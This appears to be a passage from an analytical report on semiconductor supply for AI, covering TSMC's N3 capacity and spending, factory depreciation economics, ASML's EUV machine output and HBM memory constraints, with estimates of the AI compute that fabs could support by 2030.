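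Adding dense Turins at the same rate, one for every two Rubins, would cut GPU output by 6 to 13% and supply more than twice as many cores. The CPU work can need little silicon. In the sizing example of 10,000 agents, the 42 Turins take less than one wafer, while the 120 to 600 GPUs that generate the agents' text would take 6 to 30 wafers if they were Rubins, even at 20 per wafer.

Giving up 17% of GPUs is worthwhile only if each remaining GPU does at least 20% more useful work (1 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 1.2). In most of Amazon's training runs, executing the tests took 8 to 11% of each step, so even if extra CPUs made the tests instant, the steps would run only 9 to 12% faster. That would justify giving up 7% of GPUs but not 17%. In the runs with two test suites per attempt, tests took 38% of the time, so making them instant would speed up training by about 60%. The best use of a wafer can therefore differ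 between training runs at the same company.

These trade-offs assume that N3 wafers limit accelerator production. If CoWoS or HBM runs out first, TSMC can use the leftover N3 wafers for CPUs without making fewer accelerators. Dense Turins suit this well because they need neither CoWoS nor HBM. Vera is less suitable because it uses CoWoS capacity. Standard Turins and Intel's Xeons use no N3 wafers, so making more of them does not directly reduce Rubin production. However, TSMC is converting to N3 some equipment from the N5 family, which includes the standard Turin's 4-nanometre process.

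## Why does TSMC not add capacity faster?

TSMC is trying to make more N3 wafers, which would ease the competition between CPUs and accelerators. But a new factory takes three to five years to reach full output, so supply in 2026 depends mostly on what TSMC decided in earlier years. In 2023 and 2024 it spent less per year than in the two years before, probably because it did not want to own half-empty factories, and this caution caused much of the 2026 shortage.

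### Buildings, machines and time

Chip machines need a cleanroom, which is a hall with filtered air, a steady temperature, a floor that barely vibrates, and its own supplies of very pure water and gases. TSMC has to finish the cleanroom before it can install the machines. By March 2026 it had run short of finished space, and Chiam and colleagues expected that for the next two years it could not add enough capacity to meet demand.

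C.C. Wei said in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026 but will start volume production there only in the third quarter of 2027, at least 18 months later. During that time it has to install the machines, tune them and check that they make working chips. If the 2027 date refers to the first wafers, accelerators made from them will ship between about December 2027 and April 2028.

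The schedule below combines TSMC's April call with the October update in NOWnews.

| New N3 factory | Start of volume production | State of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | Announced by April 2026 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 | Machines going in |
| Tainan, one more | First half of 2028 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 | TSMC chose N3 for it by April 2026 |

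The two Tainan dates are less than two years after the announcements. TSMC presumably started preparing the sites earlier or is using buildings it had planned for something else.

Land and electricity limit how much TSMC can build in Taiwan. The company gives its newest node priority there because the engineers who developed the process need to work close to the production lines. This leaves less room to expand N3 there and helps explain why two of the four factories are abroad. When an analyst asked in January whether data centres would have enough power, Wei said he worried about electricity in Taiwan first, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In Arizona, TSMC has to obtain permits for each new building.

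Machines seem to be a smaller problem for now. TSMC said in July that it plans with its toolmakers well in advance and did not foresee bottlenecks in its expansion. But Wei said that chip testers were in short supply and that inflation was making tools more expensive. EUV machines may become a tighter limit later in the decade.

TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Thirteen are in Taiwan, and some are packaging plants, which don't make wafers.

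### More wafers from the factories it has

TSMC has several ways to raise N3 output before the new factories open. One is to run its lines above their rated capacity. That rating allows for time lost to maintenance and setup, so a line that loses less time can exceed 100%. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026.

TSMC can also process some layers of an N3 chip in factories built for older nodes, because only the finest layers need the newest machines. Each layer moved frees machine time for more N3 wafers.

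Converting N5 lines adds more capacity, because the two nodes use many of the same kinds of machine, but TSMC then makes fewer N5 wafers. TSMC is also closing two old factories, which use smaller wafers, and will reuse the space to support advanced production.

Wei said in January that AI tools had helped TSMC's factories, and that a productivity gain of 1 or 2% was free to the company. Press estimates imply that TSMC will make roughly 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026, so a 2% gain would add about 38,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about six Rubin GPUs per wafer, so the extra wafers would be enough for about 230,000 GPUs.

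Together these measures have probably added a lot of capacity. By the same press estimates, N3 capacity is growing by almost 40% during 2026, before any of the four new factories opens. TSMC's total shipments, which include old nodes, rose about 10% in the third quarter, to 4.476 million wafers, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). But TSMC cannot repeat most of these gains, because it can convert an N5 line only once, and a line that already runs above its rated capacity can produce little more.

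### What an idle factory costs

A company spreads the cost of its machines over several years, as cloud companies do with servers. For a chip factory, the charge per wafer is:

depreciation per wafer = tool cost ÷ (life in years × yearly capacity × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of capacity in use. Suppose a factory has $15 billion of tools, depreciated over five years, and can make 300,000 wafers a year. Depreciation is $3 billion a year whether the factory is full or empty. That comes to $10,000 per wafer at full utilisation and about $16,700 at 60%.

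To estimate the profit from this, assume that TSMC sells each wafer for $20,000, the price Epoch AI uses for N3, and spends $4,000 on each for materials, power and staff. The $4,000 is a guess, and the example leaves out the cost of the building.

| Utilisation | Depreciation per wafer | Yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | $1.8 billion profit |
| 80% | $12,500 | $0.84 billion profit |
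| 60% | $16,700 | $0.12 billion loss |
| 50% | $20,000 | $0.6 billion loss |

On these numbers, TSMC should build quite freely. A full factory earns three times as much as a half-empty one loses, so building is profitable on average if the chance of filling the factory is above one in four.

That calculation assumes TSMC loses every sale it cannot serve, but most customers have no other supplier and will wait. If three quarters of them buy the same wafers from TSMC later, TSMC loses only a quarter of the profit on missed sales, or $0.45 billion a year in the example. Building is then worthwhile only if the chance of filling the factory is above 57%. TSMC therefore loses little by expanding cautiously, while its customers bear most of the cost of a shortage.

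A slump would also be worse than the table shows, because prices could fall along with orders and every factory would lose utilisation at the same time. If the price in the half-empty factory dropped to $16,000, the loss would double to $1.2 billion a year. TSMC is heavily exposed to this risk, since property, plant and equipment made up 47% of its assets at the end of 2025, according to its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*.

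### Five years at TSMC, eight at Intel

TSMC depreciates its machines quickly. An analyst on the April call noted that N3 production began in late 2022 and that TSMC would finish depreciating some of the equipment by 2027, which implies a depreciation period of about five years. Intel also used five years until January 2023, when it extended the period to eight years for certain production machinery, according to its 2022 annual report.

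With an eight-year life, the example factory's depreciation is $6,250 per wafer at full use and about $10,400 at 60%. Intel can therefore report depreciation per wafer 37.5% lower than TSMC's for the same machines, although both would have paid the same cash. A longer life makes a half-empty factory look less bad in any one year's accounts, but it does not make the investment safer.

TSMC's shorter depreciation period puts more of the cost of machines into a node's first years. The company expected the start of N2 production to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. After that period, the machines can keep producing for years with no depreciation. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said margins on older nodes are generally very high at that stage. TSMC can therefore afford mistakes on a new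 node if the older ones stay busy.

### What a firm commitment changes

Customers can take on some of the risk. In the example, if they sign non-cancellable orders for 80% of the output for five years, TSMC's worst result is a profit of $0.84 billion a year, and it no longer has to guess whether demand is real.

A prepayment works like a deposit. Suppose a customer pays TSMC $5 billion in advance. TSMC deducts the money from later bills, or keeps it if the customer does not buy. Spread over five years, the deposit is worth $1 billion a year, more than the $0.6 billion that a half-empty factory loses. It matters because the customer loses money if its forecast was wrong. TSMC does not need the deposit to pay for machines, since it had $110 billion in cash and marketable securities in June 2026.

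A customer's commitment has to last about as long as the tools take to depreciate. A two-year order for the whole output covers only two fifths of the cost of the tools. The commitment's value also depends on whether the customer can pay, and the money often comes from companies further down the chain. TSMC sells to Nvidia, Nvidia to a cloud company, and the cloud company to an AI lab. Patel says that for about four months suppliers refused to sign computing deals with OpenAI because they doubted it had the money, and changed their minds once it had raised a very large sum.

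Customer commitments also do not speed up construction. If a customer paid for a factory in December 2026 and TSMC had no site ready, the first wafers would come between late 2028 and late 2029.

### TSMC's spending

The figures for 2023 and earlier are calculated from two totals that TSMC gave in January, $167 billion for the five years to 2025 and $101 billion for the last three of those years.

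| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | about $66 billion together, or $33 billion a year |
| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion |

In 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, TSMC planned to spend $100 billion over three years. It spent about $96 billion.

TSMC raised both its sales forecast and its budget during 2026. The October figures come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

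| Results call in 2026 | Forecast revenue growth for 2026 | Capital budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| April | Above 30% | High end of $52–56 billion |
| July | Slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
| October | About 44% | $60–64 billion |

TSMC's capital budget has grown roughly in line with sales. The company spent about a third of its revenue on capital equipment and buildings in 2024 and 2025, and should spend about 35% in 2026. Part of the July increase pays for more expensive tools and does not add capacity. N2 capacity also costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3, and TSMC expects A14 to cost even more.

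TSMC had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News. To reach the low end of its budget, it has to spend about $19 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. Companies often pay for machines when they arrive, so a large delivery could explain such an increase. If spending does not rise that much, construction or delivery delays are a more likely reason than doubts about demand.

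On the October call, Wei said that TSMC usually adds little capacity to a node once it reaches its planned size, but that strong demand for N3 had led it to add more. He expected N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. According to one analyst, TSMC had presented N2 growth of around 70% a year from 2026 to 2028 at a technology event earlier in the year. Wei said in July that the figure had since increased. TSMC had sent a team to the United States to look at data centres under construction and their power supply, and Wei was satisfied with what it found. Hardwareluxx reports that he saw no sign of demand cooling.

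TSMC expects to spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. It has not given a figure for 2027, but Shanghai Metals Market reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the analysts' consensus is $75 billion. Wei said the company was planning cautiously for 2027 because expensive components and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer products, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026).

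### Did TSMC build too little?

Chiam and colleagues write that the surge in AI orders for N3 caught TSMC "flat-footed". They point out that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

TSMC could have afforded to spend more. At the prices in the example factory, an extra $10 billion in each of 2023 and 2024 would have bought tools for about 400,000 N3 wafers a year, or a fifth of estimated 2026 output. Those tools would add $4 billion a year in depreciation, while TSMC's net profit was $23.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

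The shortage costs TSMC's customers far more than it costs TSMC. A wafer that brings TSMC about $20,000 holds between six and 20 Nvidia Rubin chips. If each chip sells for $40,000, which is a guess, each missing wafer costs Nvidia between $240,000 and $800,000 in sales, and AI labs lose the use of the chips.

TSMC had good reason not to expand faster in 2023. Its revenue fell that year as phone and PC makers used up their stocks of chips, and ChatGPT was only about a month old when the year began. TSMC also could not rely on customers' forecasts, which it finds add up to more than the market can absorb. Financing was still a worry in late 2025, when investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the computing it had ordered. When an analyst asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "also very nervous about it" and that careless spending would be a "big disaster" for TSMC.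 He said he had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies about their returns from AI, and had checked their finances.

More N3 lines would not have increased accelerator output in 2024 and 2025 either, because CoWoS packaging and HBM limited it. Accelerators used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025.

The decision to keep spending flat in 2024 is harder to defend. By the end of that year, the four largest accelerator designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so TSMC could see strong demand in its own factories. TSMC also says it works with customers at least two to three years ahead and has a very good idea of their product plans, so it must have known in 2024 that several accelerator families would move to N3 around 2026. It could not have known how many chips customers would need, but building some extra N3 cleanrooms would have cost little, because an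 empty building is much cheaper than one full of machines.

Overbuilding is a bigger risk in 2026 than it was in 2024. About 20 factories will open within a few years of each other, so a fall in AI spending around 2028 would come before many of them were full. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether it would dip before then. Factories abroad also cost more to run. TSMC expects them to take three to four percentage points off its gross margin in later years, which would be $5–7 billion a year at 2026 revenue.

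### Could Samsung or Intel fill the gap?

TSMC would have a stronger reason to build early if customers could easily move to another foundry, because a missed sale would cost it more. Wei said in April that TSMC prepares capacity for its customers' demand and not because of competitors, but in July he said that it always considers the competition.

Samsung has the better-known outside customers. Chiam and colleagues list Tesla, for its AI5 and AI6 chips, which Tesla is also developing with TSMC. They also report that Samsung's foundry has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, but do not say with which chip. In July 2025 Samsung announced a Tesla contract worth about $16.5 billion. The contract runs to the end of 2033, so it averages about $2 billion a year, little more than 1% of TSMC's expected revenue in 2026.

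Samsung can pay for more factories with its memory profits. But memory margins are currently so high that Wei joked about being jealous, so Samsung has a good reason to use new cleanrooms for memory first.

Intel still earns little from outside foundry customers. Chiam and colleagues note that American companies may gain favour with their government by using Intel's foundry. But Intel is short of capacity for its own Xeons, and the 14A process it is offering to others is two years from high-volume production.

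Neither TSMC nor Samsung publishes the yields of its newest nodes, so outsiders have to judge by leaks and by what customers do. Tesla is developing the same chips with both companies, which suggests that it is not ready to depend on Samsung alone. Low yield can cancel out a low price. If 70% of the dies on one foundry's wafers work and only 40% on a cheaper rival's, the buyer needs 75% more wafers from the rival to get the same number of working chips. Even if the rival charges two thirds as much per wafer, each working chip costs about 17% more.

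Timing is the larger obstacle. In July Wei said that it takes about five years to learn a new foundry's technology, prepare capacity and raise output. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, and in January he estimated three to five years. Even on the January estimate, a designer that signed with a new foundry in mid-2026 would wait until some time between mid-2029 and mid-2031 for large volumes. Tesla's chips could arrive sooner because work on them began earlier.

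Intel can help sooner with packaging, because a chip designer can keep TSMC's dies and have Intel join them. Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's EMIB packaging to some degree for TPU and Trainium, according to Chiam and colleagues. Wei welcomes this, since TSMC's own packaging lines are full and customers who find packaging elsewhere can buy more of its wafers.

Samsung and Intel also have little advanced capacity. Epoch AI's central estimate is that all manufacturers other than TSMC together have about 10% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below. If they all doubled that capacity, they would add as many wafers as an 11% expansion at TSMC.

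Elon Musk's companies have proposed a more radical alternative, their own chip factory called Terafab. NOWnews reports that Wei said in October that TSMC was in talks about the project and had sent a team to assess sites in Texas, but he insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory itself. A new factory in Texas would take as many years to build as one in Arizona.

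## How many gigawatts of AI compute could chip factories support by 2030?

The factories that TSMC announced in 2026 should be running by 2030, and AI companies already have plans for that year, which they state in gigawatts of new data centres. The best-known estimate of how many gigawatts chip factories could support is Patel's, from the podcast interview in which he also discussed the life of accelerators. In March 2026 he calculated that the world's EUV lithography machines could make chips for about 200 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade, seven to ten times the 20 to 30 gigawatts he gave for 2026.

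Patel counts only the power the servers draw. Cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 30%, so 200 gigawatts of servers would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of supply.

### From EUV machines to gigawatts

Patel starts with the number of wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems, then counts the EUV passes they require. One pass exposes a whole wafer once. An N3 wafer needs about 70 lithography layers, 20 of which use EUV. He gives a total of roughly 2 million passes per gigawatt but no separate figures for N5 and DRAM. The table uses an assumed 14 passes for each N5 wafer, which leaves about five for each DRAM wafer.

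| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Passes per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| N5 logic | 6,000 | about 14 (assumed) | 0.1 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 (implied) | 0.8 million |

The next step is the output of one machine. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime:

75 wafers × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds up to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. He estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines and that ASML, the only company that makes them, would ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. That brings the total to about 700 machines, enough for 200 gigawatts a year.

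Patel estimates that the 3.5 EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of AI compute cost $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay several times the current price for EUV machines, so if output stays near 100 a year, it will be because ASML and its suppliers can't build them faster.

### A check against wafers

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.28 million N3 wafers at TSMC in 2025. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would have been enough for 23 gigawatts of Rubin systems. SemiAnalysis's lower counts, which add up to 1.19 million, give 22 gigawatts. Most of the wafers became phone and PC chips instead.

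At the same rate, the estimated 1.1 million or so N3 wafers for AI in 2026 would make 20 gigawatts, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips on the N5 lines add to that. In 2027, AI's estimated 86% share of 2.4 million N3 wafers would make about 37 gigawatts. The 2026 result agrees with Patel's figure of 20 to 30 gigawatts, but this is weak confirmation because SemiAnalysis produced both the AI share and the wafers per gigawatt.

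To make 200 gigawatts of Rubin-like systems, foundries would need 11 million wafers a year on N3 or newer nodes, or about 920,000 a month. Press reports put N3 capacity at 210,000 a month by the middle of 2027. N2 lines will add to that, but the wafer supply for AI would still have to grow 75% a year for three years after 2027.

TSMC's expected spending is growing much more slowly. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (LaPedus, 2026) quotes Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen, who reported expectations of $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. If the number of wafers used for AI grows 30 to 60% a year after 2027, they will support about 80 to 150 gigawatts in 2030. Growth of 60% probably requires TSMC to keep moving wafers from phones to AI, but few phone wafers will be left on N3 by 2027.

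### Changing one assumption at a time

Patel's calculation reduces to one formula:

gigawatts a year = machines × AI's share of their time × passes per machine ÷ passes per gigawatt

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as Patel set them.

| Input | Patel's value | New value | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of machine time | 100% | 75% | 150 |
| AI's share of machine time | 100% | 50% | 100 |
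| Machines working in 2030 | 700 | 600 | 171 |
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 50 | 133 |
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 85 | 227 |
| EUV passes per N3 wafer | 20 | 25 | 176 |
| EUV passes per N3 wafer | 20 | 15 | 232 |

The estimate depends most on AI's share of EUV machines, and Patel says AI will not get all of them. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 20 to 30 gigawatts for 2026 occupy 70 to 105 of the roughly 300 machines, or about a quarter to a third. Phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers need the rest. CPU-only servers for agents also take EUV time. Adding one dense Turin CPU for every two Rubin GPUs would take about 3,300 more N3 wafers per gigawatt, 6% on top of Patel's 55,000.

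The row with 600 machines leaves out those that ASML ships in 2030. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it. Patel says this takes many months, so a machine shipped in 2030 will contribute little before 2031.

Throughput is harder to judge. ASML specifies its current machine at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. Much of the gap is presumably because ASML quotes the speed at a fairly low light dose, while factories expose the finest layers for longer. Older machines are also slower.

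Even 75 wafers an hour may be too high an average for the whole fleet. About 250 machines running at that rate would have made 148 million passes in 2025. Epoch AI's worldwide wafer counts, 1.4 million on N3 and 2.4 million on the N5 family, account for only about 62 million. Memory, early N2 production and some 7-nanometre-class chips used part of the remainder. If idle time or development work took up half of the remainder, the fleet averaged about 53 productive wafers an hour, which would put the ceiling near 140 gigawatts.

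Machines are getting faster, which Patel left out for simplicity. ASML will introduce a model that processes 260 wafers an hour in 2027, and MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) mentions about 330 an hour by 2031. ASML also sells upgrades, many of them software, that speed up machines already in factories.

The number of EUV layers could rise or fall. Newer nodes tend to need more of them. New High-NA EUV machines, which print finer lines, can replace several exposures with one, but TSMC plans to use them in volume only around 2030.

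Better compute per watt can leave the gigawatt ceiling unchanged or lower it, depending on whether chips do more work or use less power. If a new chip does twice the work of a Rubin at the same power, factories can still support 200 gigawatts, and those gigawatts do twice as much computing. If it does the same work at half the power, each gigawatt holds twice as many chips and needs twice as many wafers. The ceiling then falls to 100 gigawatts, although the total computing is the same as with Rubins.

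A chip designer can also raise the gigawatt figure without adding much computing. Patel says AI chips draw about one watt per square millimetre, and that doubling the power might give only 20% more performance. The same wafers would then need almost 400 gigawatts of data centre capacity. When chips are the limit, computing per wafer is a better measure than gigawatts of what a factory can support.

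### What AI companies say they want

According to the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030. That is 52 gigawatts a year, about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts. Patel finds this reasonable because he expected OpenAI to get about a quarter of the Blackwell chips installed in 2026. But 52 gigawatts would take about 180 EUV machines and 2.9 million N3 wafers, which is 50% more than TSMC's estimated total N3 output in 2026.

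It would also be a very large step up for OpenAI. By Patel's account, the company had about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and was heading for 6 by the end of 2026 and 12 a year later. To add 52 in 2030, it would have to double its yearly addition three years in a row.

Elon Musk has also talked of putting 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together these ambitions total 256 gigawatts, which exceeds the EUV ceiling even without counting phone chips. Putting data centres in orbit would not get around this limit, because they need the same chips.

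The ambitions would also be hard to pay for. At $50 billion a gigawatt, OpenAI's 52 gigawatts would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. Patel estimated that total AI investment in 2026, including deposits for later years, was about $1 trillion. For chipmaking machines to be the only obstacle, either a gigawatt would have to become much cheaper or AI companies would have to earn revenue on a scale that no industry has reached.

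### Does ASML set the limit?

Patel expects a lack of cleanrooms to hold back chip production in 2026 and 2027, and a lack of EUV machines to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. ASML has since raised its production plans for standard EUV machines, which the industry calls low-NA EUV.

| Year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's figures, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | not given | 44 shipped |
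| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | between 80 and 100 | about 110, perhaps more |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | not given |

In April, ASML promised at least 60 machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) was planning to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and studying another 30% for 2028. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet told analysts that both increases would fit in its existing buildings, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Finance chief Roger Dassen said 30% more machines in 2027 would mean about 45% more wafer capacity, because ASML would stop making its slowest model.

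In July Dassen called 85 machines a good balance between demand and supply. But three months later Fouquet said that the two 30% increases would not meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to add more from 2028, according to Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that some customers wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030. ASML has started a large expansion in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't open until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

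Patel was right that EUV machines would become scarce, but he underestimated how fast ASML could increase output. Its shipments will rise by almost half in 2026. If it ships 110 machines in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, the fleet will reach about 755, enough for 216 gigawatts on Patel's other assumptions. If shipments instead rise 30% in both 2029 and 2030, the fleet will reach about 865, enough for nearly 250 gigawatts.

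ASML gains from talk of scarcity. It has just negotiated higher prices with its main customers and expects the full effect from 2028. In March, Patel described it as a company that never raised prices by more than its machines improved. But demand from customers who order machines two or more years ahead is probably real, because they are committing to a forecast.

The immediate shortfall looks small. In July, Sankar estimated that TSMC would want about 45 ASML machines in 2027 and get 38 of the 88 he expected ASML to ship. TSMC makes only the logic chips, which take about two machines per gigawatt, so seven more machines would support roughly 3.5 more gigawatts a year.

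Sankar's figures also allow a rough estimate of growth at TSMC. At two machines per gigawatt, 38 new machines add logic capacity for 19 gigawatts a year. If TSMC gets the same share of 110 machines a year in 2028 and 2029, each year's delivery adds about 24 gigawatts. If AI gets all the new capacity, these three additions raise the total from 37 gigawatts in 2027 to a little over 100 in 2030, which is within the range of 80 to 150 gigawatts estimated from wafer counts.

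### Why ASML's suppliers expand slowly

An EUV machine has four main parts. The light source, made by an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, hits each falling droplet of tin with a laser three times to make it give off EUV light. Mirrors direct the light onto the photomask and then onto the wafer. Two stages, one holding the mask and one holding the wafer, move quickly in opposite directions as the machine scans. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, so most parts must be accurate to less than 1 nanometre, according to Patel.

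The mirrors are the hardest part to make in larger numbers. Patel thinks each machine has about 18, or nearly 1,200 for 65 machines and almost 2,000 for 110. Only the German company Zeiss supplies them. ASML says in its annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Only two sites, both in Germany, can build the optical columns.

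Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres at one of them, Oberkochen. Staff moved into the first completed building in July 2026, four years after construction began, and ZEISS (2026) describes their new spaces as offices. A single mirror takes months to produce, and Bits&Chips' *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* notes that Zeiss has held up EUV output twice before, when chipmakers first adopted the technology and again during the pandemic. Zeiss says it is building more capacity at another site and can expand further if necessary.

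Patel also blames caution. Nvidia plans for a little less computing than AI labs want, and each company further down the supply chain plans for less again, because suppliers remember earlier booms that ended badly. That explanation was stronger in March than it is now, since ASML is preparing to build machines for 2028 before it has all the orders. But construction would still take four years and optics specialists can't be trained quickly, so a decision in 2027 to expand Zeiss again might add few machines before 2031.

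### Could older factories fill the gap?

The host suggested getting around the EUV limit by making accelerators on 7-nanometre lines. Chipmakers can print 7-nanometre chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing each fine layer several times, as Chinese factories do. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while an early Blackwell chip performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which engineers could bring to a new 7-nanometre chip. The host thought old lines might add 50 or even 100 gigawatts.

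Patel replied that comparing raw arithmetic speed understates the difference. A large model runs on many chips, and DeepSeek has spread one over 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. A 7-nanometre chip holds fewer transistors, so the model needs more chips and more of its data has to cross the slower links between them. Patel said that on DeepSeek and Kimi models at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell has about 20 times the performance of Hopper, the previous generation.

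That example partly supports the host. Blackwell and Hopper come from the same generation of factory technology, as Patel pointed out, so better networking, memory and system design must account for almost all of the gain. A new 7-nanometre chip could copy some of those improvements and join several dies in one package, as Huawei has done. Patel replied that designers can do the same with 3-nanometre dies, so the older chips would never catch up.

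The host's estimate of 50 to 100 gigawatts is too high even on his own figures. He guessed that the world has about as much 7-nanometre capacity as 3-nanometre, roughly 150,000 wafers a month. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, a full year's output would make 33 gigawatts. If each 7-nanometre wafer provided a third as much computing as a 3-nanometre wafer, those 33 gigawatts would do as much computing as 11 gigawatts of Rubin. AI companies would have to displace every other product on the 7-nanometre lines to get that much.

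Making logic on older lines would free EUV time, though. Logic takes about 1.2 million of the 2 million EUV passes needed per gigawatt, so a system using 7-nanometre logic made on DUV machines would need about 1.4 EUV machines per gigawatt, all for memory. Patel accepts that AI companies may become desperate enough to do this, because the computing could be worth the higher cost and power use. But older factories would not help in a memory shortage, since a 7-nanometre accelerator needs about as much memory bandwidth for the same work.

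China may rely on this route for longer. Patel expects that by 2030 it will make its own DUV machines, perhaps 100 a year, a figure he called a shot in the dark. He also expects it to have working EUV machines by then, but not in large numbers. His 200-gigawatt estimate counts only ASML's EUV machines, so Chinese production would add to it.

### Which input runs out first?

The input in shortest supply has changed about once a year, from packaging to HBM to N3 wafers. Epoch AI attributes the 2025 HBM shortage partly to American designers switching to chips with much more memory, and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Patel's host said power was the bottleneck in 2025, but Epoch AI's component data do not cover power.

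In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run possible by 2030, rather than total capacity. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, about as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. It treated power and chips as the tightest limits, and expected packaging and HBM to constrain chip production more than wafers would, because AI used only a small share of advanced wafers. That was right for 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the accelerators' move to N3 made wafers a limit too.

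Packaging is unlikely to be the main limit in 2030, because chipmakers can expand it faster than anything else on the list. Epoch AI's sources put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. According to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026), the research firm TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, with the shortfall narrowing from about 20% to 10% during the year. Outside companies such as ASE and Amkor can also package accelerators. TSMC said in October that packaging was still short, but it has little reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer output can fill.

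### Why memory is harder to expand

HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that this will rise to nearly four times with HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin. One reason is that each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module, and every layer of the stack loses space to the vertical wires for those lines. Another is that stacking lowers yield, because a 12-layer stack fails if any layer or bond fails. If each layer has a 98% chance of working, only 78% of stacks work. Many HBM4 chips also fail to reach the speeds Nvidia wants.

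AI companies accept this drawback because an accelerator has limited room along its edges for memory connections. Patel calculates that an HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through roughly 13 millimetres of edge. Ordinary memory would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same space, one-fortieth to one-twentieth as much, and leave the arithmetic units idle. The host suggested slower accelerators with ordinary memory for agents that work unattended, but Patel doubted there was a market for them. He estimated that Anthropic could already sell its Opus model at half speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, but it doesn't, because customers with valuable work want it done sooner.

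Memory's rising share of costs also suggests that it is a bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13 to 14%. But cost shares can't show which input is scarcest, because suppliers price differently. TSMC avoids sharp price rises, so logic can be in very short supply and still account for a small share of spending, while memory makers charge as much as buyers will pay.

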